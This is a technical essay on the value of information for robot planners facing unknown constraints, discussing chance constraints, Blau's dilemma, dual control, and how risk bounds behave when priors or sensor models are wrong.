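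One reading from the 60% sensor provides about 0.02 bits of information, and several readings can be useful even when one is not. Suppose the robot takes three readings with independent errors and goes right only if all three say "left". That happens with probability 0.216 if left is forbidden and 0.064 if right is. The violation probability is then 0.3 × 0.784 + 0.7 × 0.064 = 0.28. Two readings would not have lowered it, since even two "left" reports raise the probability that left is forbidden to only 0.49. A planner that judges each reading by its immediate effect would never take the first. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes a related failure in online POMDP planners, which can miss the value of gathering information when the agent will not use it until much later.

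Whether learning about the constraint helps also depends on the other available routes. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, describes a doctor who is unsure whether a patient's hand is sprained or broken. If the two are equally likely and the doctor can only apply a cast or do nothing, any information helps. Adding a conservative treatment, such as stretching exercises, makes weak information worthless, because the doctor will prescribe the exercises either way.

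The corridors behave similarly. If each is equally likely to be the forbidden one, the 60% sensor lowers the least risk from 0.5 to 0.4. If there is also a third route with a known risk of 0.25, the robot takes it whatever the sensor reports. However, when the left corridor has its original 0.3 probability of being forbidden, the third route makes the weak sensor useful. After a "right" report, the left corridor has a risk of 0.22, so the robot goes left. After a "left" report, it takes the third route. The total risk is 0.235, compared with 0.25 without the sensor.

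De Lara proves that every possible source of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another only if the first problem consists of the second plus a separate decision whose payoff is added on. The expected number of violations fits this additive form better than the probability of at least one violation does. If the robot has to pass the corridors twice, the 90% sensor lowers the expected number of violations from 0.6 to 0.2, twice the reduction for a single pass. The violation probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10, as it does for a single pass, because the second pass always has the same outcome as the first.

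### When sensing itself breaks a constraint

Suppose that using the 90% sensor violates a constraint with probability $r$. The total risk is then $r+(1-r)\times 0.10$, which is below 0.30 only if

$$r<\frac{0.30-0.10}{1-0.10}\approx 0.222.$$

If the least risk is $m_0$ without sensing and $m_1$ after it, a sensing risk of $r$ still leaves the violation probability lower than without sensing when $r<(m_0-m_1)/(1-m_1)$. The threshold is 0.067 for the 75% sensor, and any sensing risk is too much for the 60% sensor. It makes no difference here whether the sensing risk arises under both rules or only when left is forbidden (for example, because the robot has to lean into the left corridor), since the sensor is equally accurate in both cases.

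Planners that choose viewpoints only for their information can far exceed such thresholds. In *TRACE* (2026), a robot arm moves a camera around a scene to reconstruct it. In ten simulated trials, the arm went directly to camera poses chosen by another method, ActiveGS, without a path planner. It hit the scene every time and knocked the object off the table. TRACE, which plans the arm's whole movement, had no collisions in its ten paired trials. A path planner might have prevented some of the collisions with ActiveGS, so the result shows the danger of ignoring the movement between views more than a fault in ActiveGS as people would normally use it.

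Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, tested risky sensing when the unknown affects a constraint. In their simulation, a racing car's tyre grip is unknown. Manoeuvres that load the tyres reveal the grip, but may exceed the limit on tyre force. Before each manoeuvre, the planner simulates it 1,000 times with randomly drawn friction and disturbances, and computes an upper confidence bound on the failure probability. It allows the manoeuvre only if that bound is within a set tolerance.

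| Tolerance | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Upper limit on failure probability | Result when the car drove the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.7% | no violation |
| 5% | 22 | 4.1% | tyre-force violation |
| 10% | 66 | 9.4% | tyre-force violation |

At the 1% tolerance, the planner rejected both of the informative manoeuvres that it allowed at looser settings. It had estimated their failure rates at 2% and 7% by averaging over friction values from 0.45 to 0.58. Both manoeuvres violated the constraint when tested once each at a friction of 0.45, the slipperiest value in that range. These results are compatible with the estimates because a manoeuvre that rarely fails on average can fail almost every time on the slipperiest surface. Naveed and colleagues caution that these single runs do not establish failure rates for a whole lap.

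The car could also fall back on following the centre of the track slowly, which their method assumes is safe for every plausible friction, so its minimum achievable risk was already zero once it could reach the centre line safely. The manoeuvres could only add risk, and their benefit was speed.

### A planner that maximises reward

The rover with the unknown slope limit has a similar fallback, the detour. With a risk bound of 0.1, as with 0.05, a deterministic planner scans first if it can and otherwise takes the detour, so having the scanner raises its risk from 0 to 0.02.

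| Planner ($\Delta=0.1$) | Reward without scan | Risk without scan | Reward with scan | Risk with scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 4 | 0 | 7.44 | 0.02 |
| Randomised, always scans | 7 | 0.1 | 8.13 | 0.1 |
| Randomised, may skip the scan | 7 | 0.1 | 8.58 | 0.1 |

A randomised planner uses the whole risk allowance whether or not it scans, so none of the scan's benefit goes to safety. Without a scan, it takes the direct route in half of all runs. If it always scans, it takes the direct route after every "lax" report and after 44% of "strict" ones, which brings the risk up to exactly 0.1. It does better still if it sometimes skips the scan and takes the direct route over the slope, because that avoids the scan's penalty of 1.

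A risk of 0.02 is within the 0.1 bound the owner accepted. But if the owner fitted the scanner to make the rover safer, they did not get what they wanted. The planner's objective did not favor lower risk within the bound, because a violation did not reduce the reward.

The result changes if a violation ends the mission. Suppose the rover earns the 10 only if it crosses without breaking the limit, the scan is free, and the bound is 0.2. Without the scan, the rover earns 8 on average by taking the direct route. With the scan, it earns 8.24 on average by taking the detour after a "strict" report, and its violation probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Learning about the constraint then improves both reward and safety, as it often would for a vehicle that can tip over. A robot that enters a private room loses no reward, so its designer has to build the concern for safety into the problem.

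### Making the planner use information for safety

The most direct remedy is to minimise the violation probability first and use reward only to choose among the safest policies. This works well in the two-corridor example, where the robot uses the 90% sensor and its risk falls to 0.10. The rover would still always take the detour. When one option is certain to be safe, information helps this kind of planner only if it can raise the reward without adding any risk.

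A second remedy is to have the planner maximise expected reward minus a penalty times the violation probability. Without a risk bound, the rover's behaviour depends on the penalty as follows.

| Price per unit of violation probability | Risk without scan | Risk when a scan is available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14.2 | 0.2 (direct) | 0.2 (direct) |
| 14.2 to 30 | 0.2 (direct) | 0.02 (scan first) |
| 30 to 172 | 0 (detour) | 0.02 (scan first) |
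| Above 172 | 0 (detour) | 0 (detour) |

Learning about the constraint lowers the violation probability only in the second row. In the third row, learning raises the probability, because a planner that was cautious when it knew less can now take more risk. A penalty for violations is hard to set on its own and works better alongside a bound on their probability. With a bound of 0.1 and a penalty of 20, a randomised planner has a violation probability of 0.1 without the scan and 0.02 with it. The bound also limits the risk if the designer sets the penalty too low.

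The third option is to tighten $\Delta$ when better information becomes available. Without a scanner, the randomised rover earned 7 at a risk of 0.1. With one, it can earn the same 7 at a risk of about 0.017 by following the scan plan in 87% of runs and taking the detour in the rest. Lowering the bound to 0.017 therefore uses the whole benefit for safety, while lowering it to 0.02 improves both safety and reward, which rises to 7.44. The tighter bound should apply whenever the scanner is on board, even if the rover doesn't use it. Suppose instead that the bound is 0.2 and falls to 0.02 only if the rover scans. The rover then earns 10 without scanning and 7.44 with it, so it avoids learning about the constraint.

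### Dual control

Since Feldbaum's work on dual control around 1960, engineers have studied actions that both pursue a goal and reduce uncertainty. A dual controller accounts for how its current actions affect the information it will have later. Naveed and colleagues distinguish methods that learn passively from whatever data the task produces, methods that explore in a separate phase before the task, and methods that add a weighted reward for information to the objective.

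Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, also distinguish explicit methods, which add a term that rewards information, from implicit methods, which plan through future beliefs so that information is valuable only for its effect on later decisions. A planner on the augmented state is implicit. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Hu and Fisac branch on future observations only for the first few. After that, each branch continues without accounting for further learning.

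A minimum-risk implicit planner would treat the two sensors in the corridors correctly without tuning. An explicit planner would use the 60% sensor whenever the weight on information was high enough, even though the reading could not affect its choice.

Naveed and colleagues keep information out of the objective and make exploration a separate decision. At each replanning time, their planner, Dual-gatekeeper, pairs several informative manoeuvres with backup plans. It discards pairs that fail the safety test and pairs whose extra predicted cost exceeds what remains of an exploration budget. From the rest it chooses the manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty most, and if none remains it follows a backup that it has already verified. These are their results for the racing car at a 5% tolerance:

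| Method | Lap time (s) | Reduction in friction range | Time on informative driving (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 244.85 | 0% | 0 |
| Passive learning | 77.10 | 99.45% | – |
| Weighted information, weight 0.4 | 77.90 | 99.97% | 71.00 |
| Weighted information, weight 2 | 81.55 | 99.99% | 76.45 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 76.40 | 99.95% | 10.50 |

Among the cars that learned about friction, the one that learned the most was the slowest. Passive learning gave nearly all of the benefit, because a racing car loads its tyres anyway and so gets evidence about friction. Passive learning would do much worse with an unknown such as a private room, which gives no evidence during the ordinary task. Dual-gatekeeper was 0.7 seconds faster than passive learning, but this is weak evidence for active exploration because the paper doesn't report how much times varied over repeated laps. Dual-gatekeeper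 also beat passive learning by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds in three quadrotor scenarios with unknown air drag.

Like the rover's bound, the safety test permits some risk. It applies to each plan separately, so with a 5% tolerance the risk over the whole lap can exceed 5%, and it does not favor lower-risk plans among those that meet the tolerance.

### Which uncertainty to resolve

Dual-gatekeeper ranks its manoeuvres by how much they narrow the range of the unknown, and Naveed and colleagues leave ranking by the effect on later costs to future work. The two rankings can differ a great deal. Suppose a rover can cross either sand, which is forbidden with probability 0.3, or gravel, which is forbidden with probability 0.6. Both routes then cross a bridge that is forbidden with probability 0.5, and the three constraints are independent. The rover takes the sand, with a total risk of 1 − 0.7 × 0.5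 = 0.65.

The bridge has the most uncertainty, one bit, but a perfect test of it would leave the risk at 0.65 because the rover has to cross it whatever the result. A perfect test of the sand would let the rover switch to gravel when necessary, which would lower the combined risk of the two surfaces from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the total risk to 0.59. A perfect test of the gravel would lower the total by the same amount. If the rover were allowed to abandon the trip, the bridge test would become valuable, but the rover would then also have an action that is certain to be safe.

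*Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same view to data in general. It studies which data make it possible to find the best decision for a given task, whereas much earlier work focuses on which data give the most accurate estimate. The paper contrasts its task-specific approach with Blackwell's criterion, which ranks one data set above another only if it is better for every possible task and is therefore too strict for a rover that has one trip to make.

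Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, derive a ranking for decisions under chance constraints. In their example, a coordinator recommends landing sites to competing queues of aircraft. A queue will ignore a recommendation if it can save by doing something else, and the coordinator is unsure of the queues' costs. Each recommendation must therefore be worth following with probability at least $\alpha$. With normally distributed errors, constraint $c$ becomes

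$$\bar M_c+q(\alpha)\,\sigma_c\,\pi_c\le 0,$$

where $\bar M_c$ is the queue's expected gain from deviating, $\sigma_c$ the size of the uncertainty, $\pi_c$ the probability of making that recommendation, and $q(\alpha)$ a safety factor (about 1.28 for $\alpha=0.9$). The second term is the margin that the coordinator has to leave for its own ignorance.

The shadow price $\lambda_c$ is the amount by which the best total cost rises when the margin grows by one unit. Removing the uncertainty therefore saves roughly $q(\alpha)\,\sigma_c\,\lambda_c\,\pi_c$, and since $q(\alpha)$ is the same for all constraints, the coordinator can rank them by

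$$\sigma_c\times\lambda_c\times\pi_c.$$

An uncertainty of 1.5 with a shadow price of 0.1 and a probability of 0.5 scores 0.075. A much smaller uncertainty of 0.4 with a shadow price of 1 and a probability of 0.4 scores 0.16, so the coordinator should resolve it first. The estimate is exact only for small changes, because removing a large uncertainty can change which constraints matter.

Im and colleagues tested the ranking with three queues and two landing sites. They removed the uncertainty from five constraints at a time, chosen at random, by size alone, by shadow price alone or by the full product. Choosing by the full product gave the lowest cost at every level of congestion. The saving was small when congestion was light and reached only about 4.5% at most.

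Im and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.9 throughout that comparison, so the ranking shows which information saves the most money at a fixed permitted risk. For an unknown constraint, it would favour whatever information lets the agent take the direct route, as the rover's planner does. A designer who wants fewer violations should rank sources of information by the expected fall in $m(b)$, or raise $\alpha$ as well. In a separate test, as Im and colleagues raised $\alpha$ step by step, the share of cases in which some queue could profit by deviating fell towards zero.

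### Collision rates with and without active sensing

Few experiments compare violation rates with and without active sensing, and those that do mostly concern moving obstacles or people. *SPOT* (Zhang, Huang and Dong, 2025) equips a drone with a single camera that can turn independently of the body. The planner keeps a map of where unseen people might be and estimates how likely each is to reach the drone's path. It adds a term to the trajectory's objective that favours positions from which the camera can check the most dangerous places. At a blind corner, for example, the drone stays further from the wall so that it can see round the corner sooner.

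| Planner | Runs without a collision | Time between first seeing an obstacle and its coming close (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing included in the route | 100% | 4.02 |
| Same planner, sensing term removed | 64% | 2.76 |
| Active camera, separate route planner | 72% | 3.06 |
| Route planner with no sensing objective | 40% | 1.15 |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison because their planners differ only in whether the route takes sensing into account. The drop in collisions from 36% to 0% is large, but the exact figures are less certain. Zhang and colleagues describe ten trials in each of three scenarios, and no number of successes out of 30 gives 64% or 72%.

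Hu and Fisac simulated a car trying to overtake a human driver whose intentions it does not know. They ran each planner 100 times at each of several settings. Their implicit dual planner collided in fewer than 15% of runs even at its least cautious setting, and it balanced cost and collisions better than the planners without dual control, which did not plan to learn. In one run, it drove up the middle of the road near the other car, learned from the driver's reaction, and avoided a collision when the driver changed course. All three planners without dual control collided in that run, although they replanned at every step. In another run, a planner without dual control stayed stuck behind the driver for the full ten seconds because it had not learned that the driver was willing to make room.

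The explicit dual planner also kept collisions low, but its costs were consistently higher. Planning to learn took more computation. The implicit planner needed 0.48 seconds per step, which is longer than the 0.2 seconds each simulation step lasted. A similar planner without learning needed 0.18 seconds.

In both studies, the hidden quantity is where people are or what they will do, rather than a fixed constraint. The rule that the drone or car must not hit anyone is given. Zhang and colleagues also penalise collisions in the objective, and Hu and Fisac penalise unsafe states through soft constraints. Their results are therefore evidence about planners whose objectives reward being safer. A planner that only has to keep its risk within $\Delta$ might have used the same observations to go faster.

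## Whether information can leave a risk-bounded planner worse off

Suppose the rover with the unknown slope limit has a risk bound of 0.25 and no scanner. The direct route has a violation probability of 0.2, so the rover takes it and earns 10. Suppose it then gets a free scanner that is right 90% of the time, and the bound applies at every belief. After a "lax" report, the rover still drives direct. After a "strict" report, the slope is forbidden with probability 0.69, so the rover has to take the detour, which earns 4. Its average reward falls to 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × 4 = 8.44. With perfect information it would be 8.8, which is still less than 10. The rover is safer in both cases, but it earns less of the reward that its planner maximises.

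In ordinary decision theory, information cannot leave a planner worse off. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* defines the expected value of perfect information as the rise in expected profit from knowing the uncertain outcomes at planning time, and treats it as the most that any survey could be worth. The expected value of sample information is the same measure for imperfect evidence, such as a scan, and should never exceed the value of perfect information. Neither value should be negative, because a decision-maker can ignore what it learns.

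### Blau's dilemma

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which sample information has negative value and perfect information has an even lower value.

The 90% scanner doesn't quite reproduce this ordering. The rover does worse with it than with perfect information, because false alarms cause needless detours. A sensor that flags half of the strict cases and gives no false alarms does reproduce the ordering. A flag appears with probability 0.1 and proves that the limit is strict. Without a flag, the probability of the strict limit falls to 0.11, and the rover takes the direct route.

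| Information | Average reward | Violation probability | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 | – |
| Half of strict cases flagged | 9.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Perfect | 8.8 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 90% scan | 8.44 | 0.02 | −1.56 |

Each detour reduces the reward by 6, so the loss is 6 times the probability that the report turns the rover back. The loss is smaller, but doesn't disappear, if the rover can choose at random after a bad report and the bound applies to the average over that choice. The rover's expected reward is then 9.55 with the flagging sensor and 9.1 with perfect information, both still below 10 and in Blau's order.

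The sign of the effect depends on whether the bound is below 0.2. With a bound of 0.19, the uninformed rover has to take the detour and earns 4, so the free scan is worth 4.44. At 0.2, the scan is worth −1.56.

The reason is the shape of the reward as a function of the belief. If $p$ is the probability that the limit is strict, the best reward under a bound at every belief is

$$V(p)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if } p\le\Delta\\ 4 & \text{if } p>\Delta.\end{cases}$$

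Free information can't hurt a planner whose best reward is convex in the belief, for the same reason it can't raise the least achievable risk on average. But a best reward that steps down at $\Delta$ is not convex. A belief just below the step earns the full 10, and an observation that splits this belief moves some of the probability to beliefs above the step, where the reward is lower.

The rover in the two-tunnel cave also earns less when it has more information, although Ho and colleagues use the example to argue for limits at every step. If the sensor were broken, tunnel A would just meet the cost limit and the rover would earn 12. With a working sensor that costs nothing to read, the rover takes tunnel B under their rule and earns 10.

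### The replies, 1975 to 1987

Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, doubted that there was a dilemma. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), they write that Blau "believes" the negative values and their ordering lead to one. They complain that he links the example to wider disagreements between Bayesian and classical statistics without developing the link. Later exchanges addressed the narrower question of whether a utility function can replace a chance constraint.

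In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance constraints with recourse models, in which the decision-maker can correct a bad outcome later for a penalty. They built on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, and argued that much of the practical usefulness is lost in moving from a recourse model to a chance constraint. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

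Two models that lead to the same decision can give different values for more information. Without the free scan, the rover takes the direct route under either a penalty of 20 for a violation or a bound of 0.25. A planner with the penalty gains 2.04 from the scan, while a planner that applies the bound at every belief loses 1.56.

In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983), Charnes and Cooper wrote that they had "once again" found an error in a simple artificial example meant to condemn the whole method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson replied in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this was tangential and did not change their conclusions.

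Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, studied a problem similar to that of an unknown constraint. The decision-maker knows the form of a probability distribution but not its parameter $\theta$, and can draw a sample before deciding. Jagannathan derived the value of the sample for recourse models and obtained similar results for chance-constrained ones. The analysis assumed a utility function, and under that assumption the value of information was not negative.

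LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that maximising Jagannathan's utility function is not equivalent to solving the original chance-constrained problem, so the function's good behaviour doesn't refute Blau. In *Note—Response* (1987), Jagannathan took LaValle to be claiming that the utility function must be linear in one of its arguments, and offered a counterexample to the result behind that claim. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, re-examined the equivalence and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

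Whether information can leave the rover worse off depends on linearity. Suppose the planner has no bound and instead subtracts $100p^3$ from its reward whenever it drives direct at belief $p$. At $p=0.2$ the penalty is only 0.8, so the uninformed rover scores 9.2, while a rover with perfect information averages 8.8. A smooth penalty can therefore also give information a negative value if it rises fast enough with the probability. A penalty proportional to $p$ never does, because the best score is then the higher of two straight lines, which is convex.

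### Why no utility function matches a fixed bound

Work in finance supports LaValle's objection. *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* (Arzac, 1974) considers an investor who maximises expected wealth while keeping the probability of ruin below a fixed limit. Such an investor would not accept even slightly more risk than the limit allows, however large the gain in wealth. Arzac notes that this violates the continuity and independence axioms of utility theory, so no utility function can represent the investor's preferences. Karl Borch had already made the same observation.

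Continuity, which some authors call the Archimedean axiom, requires some mixture of a good option and a bad one to be exactly as good as an option ranked between them. Driving over a slope known to be safe is better than the detour, and driving over one known to be forbidden is worse, so some gamble between the two drives should be exactly as good as the detour. No such gamble exists for a planner with a bound of 0.25, because it prefers the gamble to the detour at a violation probability of 0.25 and refuses it at 0.2501.

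Violating the independence axiom leads directly to Blau's dilemma. When the rover knows that the limit is strict, the bound makes it prefer the detour to the slope. The axiom requires this preference to hold when each option becomes one branch of a gamble and the other branch is the same for both. Suppose that the other branch, with probability 0.8, is that the limit is lax and the rover drives direct. The gamble with the detour then earns 8.8 with no risk, and the gamble with the slope earns 10 with a risk of 0.2. The axiom requires the rover to prefer the detour gamble, but with a bound of 0.25 it prefers the slope gamble. A perfectly informed rover faces the detour gamble, and an uninformed rover faces the slope gamble.

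An investor who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[W]+c\,\Pr(\text{ruin}),\qquad c<0,$$

a result that Arzac takes from Harry Markowitz. In the rover's terms, this is reward minus a fixed penalty for each unit of violation probability. With a penalty of 20, the rover scores 6 without information, 7.4 with the flagging sensor, 8.04 with the 90% scan and 8.8 with perfect information. All three sources are now worth having.

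Arzac still saw a use for chance constraints. He suggested solving the problem for every possible limit, so that the investor can see how much expected wealth each level of safety costs, and then discarding the solutions that no fixed penalty would select. In his example, the candidate portfolios have ruin probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 and expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. The middle portfolio is the best of the three for a limit of 0.55. But a coin toss between the other two also has a ruin probability of 0.55 and yields 1.005 on average, so Arzac rejects the middle one as inefficient. Ayton and Williams used a similar case with three actions to criticize penalties, because no penalty selects the middle option. Their objection is valid if the agent can't toss a coin and the owner has a fixed limit, but Arzac's investor has no such limit and instead accepts risk in exchange for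 wealth at a given rate.

### Ignoring a free scan

When the bound applies to risk as assessed at the outset, the rover can take the direct route whatever the scanner reports and still get its reward of 10. More generally, any policy available without an observation is still available with it and has the same reward and overall risk, so a free observation never lowers the best achievable reward.

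Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves a parallel result for a different kind of cautious agent, one that considers a set of plausible probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected payoff over the set. Information never has negative value for this agent if it may use policies that ignore the signal, but it can if the agent has to respond to the signal.

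In Iskandar's example, one action always yields a reward of 0. The other yields 1 if the signal matches a hidden state and −1 if it doesn't. The signal always matches the state under one plausible distribution and never matches it under the other. An agent that may ignore the signal can guarantee a reward of 0, but one that must take different actions after different signals can guarantee only −0.5, even though receiving the signal doesn't itself reduce the reward. A bound at every belief puts the rover in a similar position. It may still ignore the scan by always taking the detour, but it may no longer always drive direct, which is what it would have chosen.

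The drawback of keeping that policy available is that a rover with perfect information and a risk bound set at the outset may knowingly drive onto a forbidden slope in a fifth of all runs. Once the rover learns that the slope limit is strict, RAO*'s adjustment raises the risk bound to 0.25/0.2 = 1.25, which imposes no restriction because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The rover must also carry the adjusted limit forward to earn 10. If it replans after the scan with a fresh bound of 0.25, it takes the detour after a "strict" report and earns 8.44, the same as with a bound at every belief. An engineer who applied the bound only at the outset to avoid Blau's dilemma could therefore reintroduce the dilemma by restarting the planner.

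Obeying every plausible constraint avoids both problems. If the true constraint is among the candidates, new evidence can only remove candidates, so it can open routes but never close one. The rover earns 4 with or without the 90% scan, which never rules out the strict limit entirely, and 8.8 with perfect information. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, reach a similar rule from the axioms. They report Fishburn and LaValle's view that continuity is the only axiom a person could defensibly reject, for instance by treating any chance of a violation as infinitely bad. Such a person should consider only designs with no chance of a violation, but in typical engineering problems these either don't exist or are too expensive.

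### Paying not to look

A rover with a risk bound at every belief skips the scan if scanning is optional. If the scanner runs automatically and the model includes an action that switches it off, the planner will give up as much as 1.56 in reward to use that action.

The rover will also take risks to avoid information. Suppose switching off the scanner means reversing across rough ground, with a 0.05 chance of a violation. Reversing and then driving direct has a total risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24, which is within the bound. The rover would accept this plan for its reward of 10, even though leaving the scanner on would give a risk of 0.02.

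No designer would ask for a planner that avoids information, but this behaviour follows from the problem as stated, and a better solver would find it more reliably. It could be hard to notice in a robot with many observations to choose from. The cleaning robot, for example, has to keep its risk of entering a private room within 0.05. If it believes the study is private with probability 0.04, it may clean there. The owner may have left a note about the study in the hallway. Reading it could only rule out cleaning that the robot is already allowed to do, so the planner would prefer a route that avoids the hallway. In a log of the robot's movements, this would look like any other choice of route.

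With a bound at the outset, the rover may act against evidence it already has, while with a bound at every belief, it may give up reward to avoid getting the evidence. A planner that applied the limit to all free observations, whether or not the rover uses them, would avoid both problems, but its designer would have to list those observations in advance.

### Whether refusing to look is irrational

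Declining the scan is the best available policy, given the reward as written and a risk bound that applies at every belief. Any mistake is in the problem the designer gave the planner. One way to look for it is to ask what the designer would want if the limit were known to be strict.

Suppose a violation is as bad as losing $k$ units of reward. If $k$ is below 6, the designer would want the rover to cross even a slope known to be forbidden, but the bound prevents this. If $k$ is above 6, the designer would want the detour, and perfect information is worth $0.2k-1.2$, which is positive. The designer would not want the rover to refuse perfect information in either case. The calculation gives a negative value because it counts the reward lost to detours but leaves out the violations they prevent.

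Bordley and Pollock give a simpler example of how a bound can misrepresent what matters. Suppose one design meets all of its safety constraints with exactly the required probability, and another costs a penny more but always meets them. A chance-constrained programme always picks the cheaper design. Likewise, if the rover's detour earned 9.99 instead of 4, a planner with a bound of 0.25 would still take the direct route, accepting a 0.2 probability of a violation for an extra 0.01. In the context of product liability, Bordley and Pollock point out that a court may hold a company liable for an injury that a negligibly more expensive design would have avoided.

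They argue that a chance constraint treats risk as overriding above the limit and negligible below it, which also explains the rover's result. Before the scan, all of the rover's risk lies below the limit, so the planner ignores it. A "strict" report concentrates most of that risk in a quarter of the runs, where the planner is forbidden to take it, however large the reward.

They propose maximising the probability that the design meets all of its constraints and also reaches an uncertain performance target. If the rover's target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.8 and the detour with probability 0.4. The best plan succeeds with probability 0.824 given the 90% scan, 0.84 given the flagging sensor and 0.88 given perfect information, all above the direct route's 0.8, so the dilemma disappears. The designer chooses the target's distribution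 instead of a risk bound, and this choice determines how much performance is worth a given risk. With this target, violating a constraint is no worse than earning nothing, which may be more suitable when the violation is losing a rover than when it is intruding into somebody's bedroom.

Refusing to look has one coherent defence, which is that some harms depend on what the agent knew. Homeowners might forgive a robot that entered a private study unknowingly but be angry at one that did so knowingly. If an unknowing violation is as bad as losing 3 units of reward and a knowing one is as bad as losing 30, the uninformed rover scores 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 9.4 and the perfectly informed one scores 8.8. Declining the information is then consistent with a utility function, because the outcome includes what the agent knew.

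The defence doesn't apply to physical limits, since loose soil gives way under the rover regardless of the rover's belief. It is also doubtful for privacy, because an owner who learned that the robot had planned its route to avoid the note would be unlikely to consider the intrusion innocent.

For most unknown constraints, avoiding free evidence is a sign that the bound omits something the designer cares about. A designer who wants to keep a bound at every belief can require the rover to use free evidence before it takes a risk. With the 90% scan, this requirement reduces reward by 1.56 and the violation probability by 0.18, or about 8.7 in reward per unit of violation probability. If avoiding a violation is worth less than 8.7 to the owner, the scan should not change the route, and a bound of 0.25 at every belief is too strict.

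## Whether the risk bound holds when the model or the solver is wrong

A planner computes its violation probability from a prior over $\theta$ and a model of its sensors. Bounding that probability limits the average risk over the prior, but the risk under the actual constraint can be much higher. For example, the rover scans first and drives the direct route only after a "lax" report. The limit is strict with probability 0.2 and the scan misses a strict limit 10% of the time, so the computed risk is 0.02, but the risk is 0.10 if the limit is strict.

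That gap is consistent with a correct model. If the model is right and the operator sends rovers to many sites, about 2% of the rovers will break the limit, all at strict sites. But if half of all sites actually have a strict limit and the scan catches only 60% of those, the violation probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. That is twice a bound of 0.1, but the planner still computes 0.02.

### A wrong prior, a wrong sensor model and a missing candidate

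| Plan | Risk as computed | Strict limits are more common (0.5) | Scan catches 60% of strict limits | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Scan, then direct if "lax" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either error alone would leave the scan plan within a bound of 0.1, but their effects multiply, so the two together can exceed it. The risk of the direct route depends entirely on the prior. If the scanner works as specified, the scan plan's risk can't exceed 0.1 under any prior, so meeting the bound depends on the sensor model instead of the prior.

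A bound at every belief is more sensitive to a wrong prior than a bound at the outset. Suppose the bound is 0.05 and half of all limits are actually strict. Over the whole run, the scan plan still has a risk of exactly 0.05. After a "lax" report, however, the planner computes a risk of 0.027 for the direct route when the correct figure is 0.10.

A wrong sensor model can cause larger errors as evidence accumulates, unlike a wrong prior, which good evidence gradually corrects. Suppose the planner assumes that the rover detects three in four violations, but the detector is broken. After three crossings of a ledge with no violation detected, the planner's probability for the strict limit falls from 0.2 to 0.004. It should still be 0.2, because the crossings were uninformative.

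Learning constraints from demonstrations also requires a sensor model. The Gaussian-process method of Chou and colleagues assumes that each demonstrator follows a locally optimal path for a known cost function. If a person walks round an empty patch of floor to look out of the window, the method infers an obstacle on that patch. The method also recovers the direction in which the constraint changes at its boundary but not how steeply, so it has to assume a scale. This doesn't move the boundary at the demonstrated point, but it can change the model's uncertainty a short distance away.

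If the designer leaves the true constraint out of the candidates, its prior probability is zero, and Bayesian updating can never raise it. Suppose the true limit is 10 degrees and the detour crosses slopes of 12 degrees. Both candidate limits allow the detour, so the planner assigns it zero risk, and the rover breaks the true limit every time it takes the detour. Requiring the rover to obey every candidate constraint wouldn't prevent this, because the detour satisfies both.

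A Gaussian process covers far more shapes than a short list does, but the safety probability that Chou and colleagues compute still depends on their assumption that the true constraint is a random draw from the process they chose. If that process strongly favours smooth boundaries, it may put too little probability on a sharp ledge between two demonstrations.

### Sets of priors

A designer who can't justify a single prior can require the bound to hold for every prior in a set. The violation probability of a fixed policy is linear in the prior, so for a range of priors on "strict" the planner only has to check the two ends. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, the risk is at most 0.05 for the scan plan and up to 0.5 for the direct route.

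If a plan's average risk meets the bound under every possible prior, its risk under the true $\theta$ also meets the bound, provided that $\theta$ is among the candidates. The scan plan has a risk of 0.10 if the limit is strict and 0 if it is lax, so it meets a bound of 0.1, and its average reward under the original prior is still 7.44. With a bound of 0.05, the rover would have to scan again before driving. If the two scans have independent errors and the rover takes the detour after any "strict" report, its risk under a strict limit falls to 0.01 and its average reward to 6.16.

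The same set of priors stops the rover from learning if the bound applies at every belief. One of the priors assigns probability 1 to the strict limit, and no report can change that. The worst-case risk of the direct route therefore stays at 1 after any number of "lax" reports, so the rover never scans and earns 4. Capping the prior probability of the strict limit at 0.5 makes scanning useful again. The rover then needs two "lax" reports to meet a bound of 0.05, since the first lowers the worst-case risk to 0.1 and the second to about 0.012.

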